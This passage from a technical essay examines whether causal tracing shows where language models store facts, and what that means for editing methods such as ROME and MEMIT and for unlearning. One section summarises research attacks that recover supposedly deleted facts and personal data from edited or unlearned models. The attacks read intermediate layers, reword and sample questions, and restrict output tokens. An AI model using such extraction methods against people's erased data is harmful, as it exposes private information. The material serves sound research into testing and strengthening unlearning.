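Knowing where a model recalls a fact would be useful if it showed which weights to change when the fact is wrong or out of date. Locate-then-edit methods rely on a short argument to this effect:

1. Causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run, has its largest effect at layer $L$.
2. So the model stores the fact in layer $L$.
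3. So someone who wants to change the fact should edit layer $L$.

Researchers also treat a successful edit at layer $L$ as evidence that the fact was there. Tracing in GPT-2 XL led Meng and colleagues to the middle MLPs at the subject's last token. When they edited one layer at a time, edits in the same region carried over best to reworded prompts, with a peak at layer 18. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

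### The rank-one edit

Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix in one layer. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory. The key $k$ is the pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces, and the value $Wk$ is the vector that the MLP then adds to the stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key $k_*$.
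2. It uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

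$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly the neurons are usually active, alone and together. The added term has rank one because it reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction. For any other key $k$, the MLP's output changes by

$$(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

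Suppose there are only two neurons, with $k_*=(1,1)$, and $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first neuron is usually much more active than the second. A subject with key (1, 0) then receives 10% of the change, and one with key (0, 1) receives 90%. If both neurons were equally active on ordinary text, each subject would receive 50%. The edit therefore relies mainly on the neuron that other text rarely activates.

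The old fact enters the formula only through $Wk_*$, which the edit subtracts. If this layer supplied "Seattle", the subtraction removes it. If another layer supplied it, gradient descent optimizes $v_*$ to outweigh it. The method can work in both cases, as long as the subject's key is distinctive and later layers can still use the result.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of facts, each paired with a false alternative. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

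### Spreading an edit over six layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once by editing several layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they measured how much the effect of restoring a hidden state depended on the MLPs after it. The dependence was strong in the early layers and faded after layer 8, so they chose to edit layers 3 to 8. Attention in later layers reads the running sum of layer outputs, so each of the six edited MLPs can contribute part of a new fact.

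MEMIT first finds a state $z$ of the stream after layer 8, at the subject's last token, that produces the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3. At layer $l$ it asks the MLP to add

$$r^l = \frac{z-h_8}{8-l+1}$$

where $h_8$ is the current state after layer 8. Layer 3 has to supply a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all of the rest. If every edit worked perfectly and nothing else changed, each layer would supply exactly a sixth. In practice each edit alters what later layers do, so MEMIT recomputes the activations after every step.

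The edit is spread over several layers because smaller weight changes tend to be more robust. If each of six layers alone would need an equally large weight change to produce the same effect, splitting the edit equally among them would reduce its combined size (the square root of the sum of the parts' squared sizes) to $1/\sqrt6$, or about 41%, of a single-layer edit.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME and MEMIT share one objective, which is to preserve old associations while adding new ones. ROME requires the new key to produce its value exactly. MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which allows it to insert a whole batch at once:

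$$\Delta = RK^\top\,(C_0+KK^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the new keys, the columns of $R$ are the changes those keys should produce, and $C_0$ is $C$ multiplied by a constant that sets the weight of the old associations. For a single fact with key $k$, the edit achieves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the intended change, where $s=k^\top C_0^{-1}k$. With $s=4$, the edit achieves 80% of the change, while ROME would achieve all of it.

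After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% with reworded prompts. ROME scored about 50% on both. Spreading the edits across layers may not explain the gap, because MEMIT also inserted the facts as a batch, while ROME inserted them one after another. The results also don't show that the old facts were in layers 3 to 8, since the argument from the running sum applies to new contributions wherever the old ones came from.

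### Tracing and editing the same facts

If the locate-then-edit argument is right, editing a given layer should work better for facts that tracing locates there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answered correctly. It compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts.

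Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers between 1 and 28 and calculated a rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the false answer, so a score of 1 means the edit made the false answer certain. The average score was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero.

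A regression led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks. ROME did almost equally well at every layer except layer 28, so most of that figure must reflect the difference between layer 28 and the rest. ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and because layer 28 is the last layer, no later attention can carry that change to the end of the prompt. The edit would usually fail there wherever the model stored the fact. At the other layers, scores were so close to the maximum that they left little variation for tracing to explain.

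Other experiments in the study are less exposed to this problem. Hase and colleagues defined four more editing tasks, some closer to what tracing does. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on weight changes. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is "Spain".

| Task | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone, across methods | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
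|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | make "Sweden" more likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | produce "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 |

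Tracing helped most in explaining editing success for fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. Even there, it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. That was with fine-tuning on five layers, where the layer alone explained 63.4%. For reworded prompts in the original task, the layer alone explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, leaving most of it unexplained, but tracing added just 2.4 points.

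To check whether the model spreads each fact so widely that any edit hits part of it, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, tracing added 0.2 points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. All of these experiments used short English prompts about simple facts, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

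### Replies on behalf of tracing

The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose every fact is easiest to edit at layer 18, while the tracing peaks of individual facts are scattered around an average of layer 17. The two averages would be close, as Meng and colleagues found, but knowing a fact's own peak would not help anyone choose where to edit it.

According to Hase and colleagues, tracing measures where the model's activations carry information about the fact, while editing experiments measure where changing the weights best alters the answer. They still credit tracing with revealing the importance of MLPs at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. On this view, tracing can still locate the information, which is the first step of the locate-then-edit argument, but the best layer to edit cannot be inferred from that location.

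Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed in so many places because an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. They find this surprising because arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a model. But ROME can succeed at layers that are not interchangeable, because it computes a new key from the chosen layer's own neurons and a value suited to the layers that follow, rather than moving a fact unchanged from one layer to another.

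The hypothesis is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact. If they are right, a successful edit at layer 18 isn't good evidence that the fact was stored there, because an edit at layer 12 would also have succeeded.

A successful edit is weaker evidence that a layer stores a fact the more often edits also succeed at layers that do not store it. If we treat the rewrite scores for GPT-J as success rates, we might assume that an edit succeeds 99% of the time at a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time at one that does not. A successful edit should then raise the estimated probability that the layer stores the fact from, say, 50% to 50.8%.

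### The best possible edit at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a claim about attention heads that seemed to have better support. In Alpaca-7B, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, earlier researchers used probes to pick the 16 heads that best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each head's output made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same with 16 random sets of 16 heads, the random heads did much worse ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$) and often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

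However, the comparison is flawed because the random heads may have failed due to poor edits. The vector for each head comes from the same activations as the probe, so it may be mostly noise at heads where the probe does badly.

To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at each location. They trained on pairs consisting of a truthful answer $y^+$ and an untruthful answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$, using a standard method for aligning models with preferences. It minimises

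$$\sum\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^+|x)}{\pi(y^-|x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^-|x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities, $\pi$ gives the edited model's, and $\tau$ is a constant. The edited model should favour the truthful answer more than the original did, but only up to a set target, which helps to preserve its other behaviour. In each layer, the edit adds this to the stream:

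$$(a\cdot o)\sum_h W_h b_h$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes. Training sets $a$, which determines the edit's strength on a given input, and the vectors $b_h$, which determine what the edit writes. Setting $b_h$ to zero for all but the chosen heads confines the edit to those heads.

Training with all heads included produced answers that were almost always both truthful and informative. Wang and Veitch call this aligning the full model, although it changes only the matrices through which attention writes. The best edit at the 16 probe-selected heads did about as well. In many cases, the best edit at 16 random heads did too, including at sets that had failed with the simpler method. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the full alignment, and none of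 the five heads had a high probing accuracy.

If that sample is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would pass the test. A successful edit at one head would then narrow the candidates by a factor of about five, which is some evidence about location but far too little to identify a head. The choice of head still matters for editing, because 19 of the 24 heads failed the test.

The edits are also less local than they seem, because only $b$ is confined to the chosen heads. $a$ can draw on every head in the layer, so an edit to a single head can use information from all 32. The probe-selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model rates given answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more for the model's knowledge than for the text it generates, but caution that they have not established this.

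### A pathway that the model does not normally use

An edit can also succeed by creating a route to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this problem in a precise form of activation patching that changes a single direction within a component. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the component's activations on two inputs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

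$$x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit contains the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

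Suppose someone patches from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5. Patching either the first or the second unit alone leaves the output at 1. The combined patch uses information from the first unit, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which is normally zero.

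Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat arbitrary in this network. Rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes the patched direction look like the one the network uses. In a transformer, though, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with residual stream activations, which belong to separate components.

MLPs create many opportunities for this illusion. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used sentences like Zhang and Nanda's about John and Mary, and tried to change the model's information about the order of the names. Patching the whole MLP in layer 8 slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Patching one trained direction within that MLP removed 46.7% of the preference, but only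 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. They found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

The same checks can also support a patch. Patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 removed 140.7% of the preference for the correct name, so the model came to prefer the wrong one. Patching only the part of that direction that the relevant attention heads can read still removed 127.5%.

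Makelov and colleagues found directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". These effects disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that $W$ maps to zero, or when they patched the whole MLP. They also connected such patches to ROME, which edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix $ab^\top$ to $W$. This changes the output for neuron activations $x$ by $(b\cdot x)\,a$. Replacing $x$ with $x-(v\cdot x)\,v$, where $v$ can now have any length, changes the output by $-(v\cdot x)\,Wv$. For a wide range of middle layers, they could choose $v$ so that this change closely approximated ROME's. But without the part of $v$ that $W$ maps to zero, rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

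This is a possible mechanism for what Hase and colleagues observed. The neurons respond differently to different subjects, even along directions that don't affect the MLP's normal output. A rank-one edit can use that difference to produce a new answer, even if the layer never contributed to the old one. The result shows that edits can work this way in many layers, but not that every successful edit does.

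### One layer for nearly all facts

If tracing a fact does not show where to edit it, one could try every layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, did this for each fact in five datasets and three models, using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best on average, which they call a golden layer. The table gives the rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly, for four of the datasets. In each cell, the first number is for the best layer for each fact and the second is for the golden layer.

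| Model | zsRE | WikiBio | WikiRecent | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.0000 / 0.9993 | 0.8897 / 0.8256 | 0.9974 / 0.9887 | 1.0000 / 0.9871 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.9691 / 0.9667 | 1.0000 / 0.9912 | 0.9897 / 0.9792 | 1.0000 / 0.9995 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.9997 / 0.9763 | 0.9296 / 0.8538 | 0.9991 / 0.9789 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 |

Editing every fact at the same fixed layer comes within 2.4 percentage points of editing each fact at its own best layer, except on WikiBio, which tests long statements from biographies. There the gap is 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma. But the layers selected by tracing did much worse on WikiBio, with accuracies of 0.6894 and 0.6817. In these two cases, moving from the traced layer to the best fixed layer improves accuracy about twice as much as then choosing a separate layer for each fact. A separate tenth of the data led to the same choice of fixed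 layer, so its advantage does not come from having been chosen on the test facts.

One layer per model is a slight simplification, because the best layer to edit can vary with the dataset. In GPT-2 XL it was between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, but in Gemma it ranged from 13 to 35. Choosing the layer on one dataset and editing facts from another usually lowered the score only slightly, by about 1.8 points on average. Some drops were much larger. On WikiBio, Gemma scored 0.7050 at the layer chosen with zsRE and 0.8522 at the layer chosen with WikiBio.

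The best layer also depends on what the edit is for. With zsRE facts in GPT-2 XL, layer 19 was best for producing the new answer and layer 29 was best for answering related questions, although accuracy on those questions was still only 0.4844. The last layer was best for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, probably because an edit there changes little.

Tracing is still better than choosing at random. On zsRE, the layers it selected had a higher combined score than the average of three random layers in all three models (0.694 against 0.635 in GPT-2 XL, for example). This fits the earlier results, since tracing can point to a good region on average without distinguishing one fact from another. Datta and colleagues get somewhat better results with a method that does not trace activations at all. For each layer, it calculates

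$$\phi_L=\sum \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer})\cdot\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer})$$

where $\theta_L$ stands for the layer's weights and $\ell$ for the model's loss on an answer. The score is high when both losses are sensitive to changes in that layer's weights, and in similar directions. In GPT-2 XL, the layer with the highest score reached 0.711 on zsRE, and finding it was at least 30 times faster than trying every layer.

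Datta and colleagues infer from the existence of golden layers that the knowledge relevant to editing is unevenly distributed across the network. But these layers may be good targets because of their position. An edit at the subject's last token must come late enough that attention has already combined the words of the name, but early enough that later attention can carry the result to the end of the prompt. A middle layer can meet both conditions for nearly every fact, including facts it plays no part in recalling.

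So an engineer has good reason to choose the layer carefully, and can do so by testing edits on a sample of facts. A researcher who wants to use an edit as evidence that layer 18 stored a fact would also have to show that equally well-optimised edits fail at layers that did not store it. But Hase and colleagues found that ROME edits on GPT-J succeeded at nearly every layer they tried.

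## Where knowledge is stored and whether unlearning removes it

An edit works if it changes the model's output, so it needs only one layer that can override the others. Removing a fact is harder. A company that has to delete someone's phone number from a model must make every copy of the number unrecoverable. The location of a fact could therefore still matter for removal, even though it turned out to matter little for editing.

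If we subtract $c$ at layer 3 of the four-layer network, $c$ is still 1 after layer 2, where a probe can read it, even though the network would appear unable to detect two 1s in a test of its outputs. Undoing the edit restores the old behaviour. Removing the detection itself requires changing both layer 1 and layer 2, since each writes half of $c$.

Unlearning methods aim to remove knowledge from a trained model. The ideal result is a model that never saw the data in question, but retraining from scratch without that data is usually too expensive. Most methods instead fine-tune the existing model to make the unwanted answers less likely while preserving everything else.

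### Reading deleted facts from the middle layers

Patil, Hase and Bansal tested whether ROME and MEMIT can delete facts from GPT-J (*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, 2023). In the standard version, they edited the model to answer a question with the word "dummy". The edits succeeded by the usual measure.

They then tried to recover the answers with the logit lens. If $D^{(\ell)}$ is the probability distribution over tokens that it gives at layer $\ell$, the attack collects the $k$ most likely tokens from each of several layers:

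$$C=\bigcup_{\ell\in L}\text{top-}k\big(D^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The attack succeeds if the deleted answer is among at most 20 candidates. A variant collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next, because a deleted answer often becomes likely in the middle layers and then disappears. On CounterFact, the variant recovered 38% of the facts that ROME had deleted, and 18% when limited to one candidate. Some of these successes may be luck, since 20 candidates could include the right country even if the model had never learned the fact.

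When ROME inserted a false answer, which is its normal use, the attacks found the true answer for more than 99% of the CounterFact facts and at most 45% of the zsRE facts. MEMIT, which spread each deletion over three layers, was easier to attack than ROME, and the attacks recovered up to 89% of facts on zsRE. MEMIT's edits were also weaker, so this doesn't show that editing more layers removes less.

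As a defence, Patil and colleagues changed the edit's objective to also flatten the token probabilities at middle layers. The best attack through the hidden states then succeeded only 2.4% of the time on CounterFact. But rewording the question and sampling several answers still recovered 28% of the facts, about as many as before the defence.

### What later studies recovered

More recent studies have used better ways to read a layer than the logit lens, which is crude. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared models before and after unlearning and found that a linear classifier could still recover information about the forgotten data. The amount of this information shared by both versions correlated with how vulnerable the unlearned model was to attacks that reconstruct the data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes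 a test that trains a small decoder at every layer to write out the forgotten text. Such a decoder can produce the answers even when the model fails every multiple-choice question about a topic, but this counts as leakage only if the decoder did not learn the answers during training.

Two studies suggest that unlearning often acts late in the network, much like the edit to layer 3. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), activations before and after unlearning were nearly the same in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in later ones. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a behaviour. In the model QwQ, unlearning barely changed the direction that separated two contrasting conditions at layer 8 (a cosine similarity of 0.88). At layer 56, the average position along the corresponding direction went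 from +176 to −171. The researchers caution that their probes distinguish the two conditions but don't show whether the model is about to produce the behaviour, so they can't say whether an early sign of it survived.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need the middle layers. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes from an unlearned model's final scores by restricting its output to tokens relevant to the target information.

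Removing every direct copy of a fact may not be enough either. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can often rebuild a fact from related ones. For example, a model that no longer recalls the name of someone's grandmother can work it out if it knows the person's mother and the mother's mother. The paper proposes finding the sets of related facts that allow this and unlearning enough of them that the model can no longer deduce the target fact.

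### Unlearning the wrong weights

If unlearning fails because it changes the wrong weights, finding the right ones should help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The model had to forget 10% of the set. They worked with value vectors, the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream when active.

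The researchers used each of three existing localization methods to select the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant to the answers, and let unlearning change only those. They measured how much of an answer the model could complete by itself, for both the forgotten and the retained authors. They then blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in varying proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and used the area under the curve as the score. Randomly chosen vectors scored 0.529 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.582 in OLMo-2-7B, while the localization methods scored at most 0.525 and 0.542.

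The methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the retained authors only. This is the ideal that unlearning should reach.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and taught the model about the other authors by changing only those vectors.
3. They made the model unlearn these authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

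Lee and colleagues ran this comparison with four unlearning methods on each of the two models. The right vectors scored higher than the wrong ones in four of the eight cases and lower in the other four, and the difference was never more than 0.007. They also tried a more direct form of training, which pushed the MLP outputs at every layer towards those of the ideal model. The wrong vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as the right ones. They conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work.

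This is strong evidence about outputs, but when the researchers changed the wrong vectors, the ones that had learned the facts stayed exactly as they were. Restoring the changed 10% would bring all the facts back, and the scores don't show how easily further training would do the same. Both sets of vectors also included some from every depth of the model, so the comparison could not show whether it matters which layers unlearning changes. The researchers acknowledge that they trained the facts into the models artificially, and that the result may not hold when training can change every weight.

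### Where facts are looked up and where they are extracted

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that depth does matter and that most localization methods choose the wrong stage. Causal tracing and similar methods look for effects on the output, so they tend to select components that extract a fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer. If unlearning changes only those components, the fact is still in the stream and the model can reach it by another route. Guo and colleagues instead changed the MLPs that look the fact up. Following the athlete study, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

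In one experiment, the models were trained to forget that basketball players play basketball. The table gives the share of these players for whom a model still chose the right sport, first with the prompt used in training and then with a four-way multiple-choice question.

| Weights that unlearning could change | Training prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
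| Chosen by attribution patching, a fast approximation | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% |

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. They then retrained the model on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. If unlearning had only blocked access to the facts, restoring access for some athletes should help restore it for the rest. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits to components found by causal tracing, but about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Probes also showed that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after edits based on causal tracing.

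The lookup layers are clearly a better target than the components that causal tracing picks, but their advantage over changing everything is much smaller, at 11.0% against 19.6% in the table. In the retraining test, changing all weights, all MLPs or a random selection of MLPs was also competitive. On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% of the facts whichever weights had changed, so the test could not distinguish the methods. Guo and colleagues' results mainly show that unlearning must include the early layers where the fact forms. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' results, because their random vectors always included some from those layers.

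*TULIP* (2026) argues more directly for intervening before the answer has formed. The researchers copied a middle-layer state from a model that knew a fact into a model that had never been trained on it. The second model's remaining layers produced the answer, so the copied state must already have contained it. The later layers only read it out, which is a general ability that unlearning should preserve. Since an answer may form at different depths for different inputs, the method selects layers separately for each input.

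Targeting unlearning more precisely may also help. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies individual parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

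### Personal data in known weights

Nobody can check whether unlearning an ordinary fact changed the right weights, because there is no independent record of which weights store it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created such a record by choosing the weights before the models saw the data. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the model's weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Unlearning then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

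The researchers scored each method by the probability that it had changed a random weight from the forget groups more, or more in the right direction, than a random weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance. They measured the change in several ways and used each method's best score.

AlphaEdit descends from ROME and MEMIT. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change, and SimNPO fine-tunes the model without selecting a location. OracleGrad is a simple baseline that is given the correct weights and changes only those. The table shows the results for email addresses, including the share of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the model still predicted correctly.

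| Method | Localization, 1B | Tokens still correct, 1B | Localization, 7B | Tokens still correct, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 0.512 | 9.8% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | 1.6% |

The localization scores were nearly the same for birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. On the 7B model, MemFlex suppressed the addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad, although its choice of weights was no better than chance, so the outputs are little evidence of where the addresses were stored. SimNPO also did well on outputs, but it lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

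OracleGrad scores high on localization by design, so its score is not evidence that location matters. To test whether location matters, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on a separate set of personal data, then counted how many of the 100 people whose data was meant to be forgotten had details leak at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of what had supposedly been removed. The SimNPO model leaked less, and the OracleGrad model leaked least.

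This advantage did not extend to numerical fields such as phone numbers. SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for these fields, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model. SimNPO and OracleGrad also leaked details about largely the same people, so some data may be hard to remove whichever weights a method changes.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of location from that of the training objective, because OracleGrad has its own objective as well as the correct weights. Lee and colleagues kept the objective fixed but did not test whether the facts came back. Applying one objective to the correct weights and to random ones, then retraining both models, would show more directly whether location protects against leakage.

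### An exact location, but not in any layer

Boglioni and colleagues chose each group's weights individually at random from the whole network except the embeddings, the normalisation steps and the last two layers. The 1B model has 16 layers, so each group's weights are spread roughly evenly over 14 of them. We know exactly which weights learned a person's email address, but the question of which layer stores it has no answer. Knowledge can therefore be confined to a small, definite part of the network without belonging to any one layer.

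The record of weights shows where training changed the model, not what happens when the model answers a question. Weights in many layers can contribute to a result that appears in the residual stream at a single depth, so the address might still become readable at one particular layer. Someone who traced the result to that layer could be right about where it appears and still be wrong to confine unlearning to that layer.

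It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary models. Boglioni and colleagues forced the data into chosen weights, and caution that knowledge in a normally trained model may not be very localized. Their tests give some reason to expect this. With 1% or 2% of weights per group, the models could not memorise enough of the data to be useful, and they memorised more when training could change every weight.

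### The best weights to change

Even knowing the correct location may not show us where to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts by training either the model's own weights or a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). A localization score almost perfectly identified which set held a fact, performing at 0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But when they tried unlearning each of 36 facts through each set, changing the set that held the fact worked better in only 17 cases.

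This happened because unlearning through the add-on worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, not necessarily because storage is irrelevant. If each set held half of the facts, as seems likely, a correct location could match the better choice only about half the time. The add-on was a good place to intervene wherever the fact was stored, much like the layers that suited nearly every edit in the previous section.

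Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of changing them. For each group of weights $g$, they calculate

$$s(g)=\frac{e_F-\max(e_R,\,e_P,\,0)}{|e_N|+\epsilon}$$

where $e_F$ is the forgetting that a small unlearning step in that group should cause, $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the expected damage to two kinds of knowledge worth keeping, $e_N$ is the expected effect on neutral text, and $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant. The choice depends heavily on the unlearning objective. On facts from TOFU, the groups selected for two related objectives, NPO and SimNPO, had only about a quarter of their members in common.

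Choosing groups by where the model seemed to store the data did worse than choosing them at random on the TOFU facts, under both objectives. On the 7B model from *LACUNA*, it did better under both, with average scores of 5.84 against 5.11 and 1.49 against 1.04. Knowing which weights learned the data can't easily explain this advantage, because the groups were whole columns of MLP matrices and those weights were scattered across all of them.

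### Knowledge that shares its structure

Removal may also be difficult because the knowledge to be forgotten shares structure with knowledge to be kept. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, call this entanglement and treat it as separate from localization. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters and 16 layers. In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Biology articles could change only these reserved parts for a share of the training steps, which ranged from 0% to 100% across the six models. The larger the share, the further apart the model's representations of biology and other topics were.

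The researchers then used three standard methods to make each model unlearn biology, without giving the methods any information about the reserved parts. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other topics as the least entangled models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the difference must come from the models.

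For developers, this suggests deciding before training where sensitive knowledge will go, instead of searching for it afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues recommend confining such data to particular weights or modules from the start. The training method that Wybitul and colleagues borrowed was designed for this purpose. In its original use, developers delete the reserved parts after training. Those parts run through all 16 layers, so developers know where to delete, but the location is not a layer.

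## Choosing the layer a monitor reads

Monitoring is easier than unlearning in one respect, because a monitor only needs to find the information in one place, while unlearning has to reach every place from which a model could recover it.

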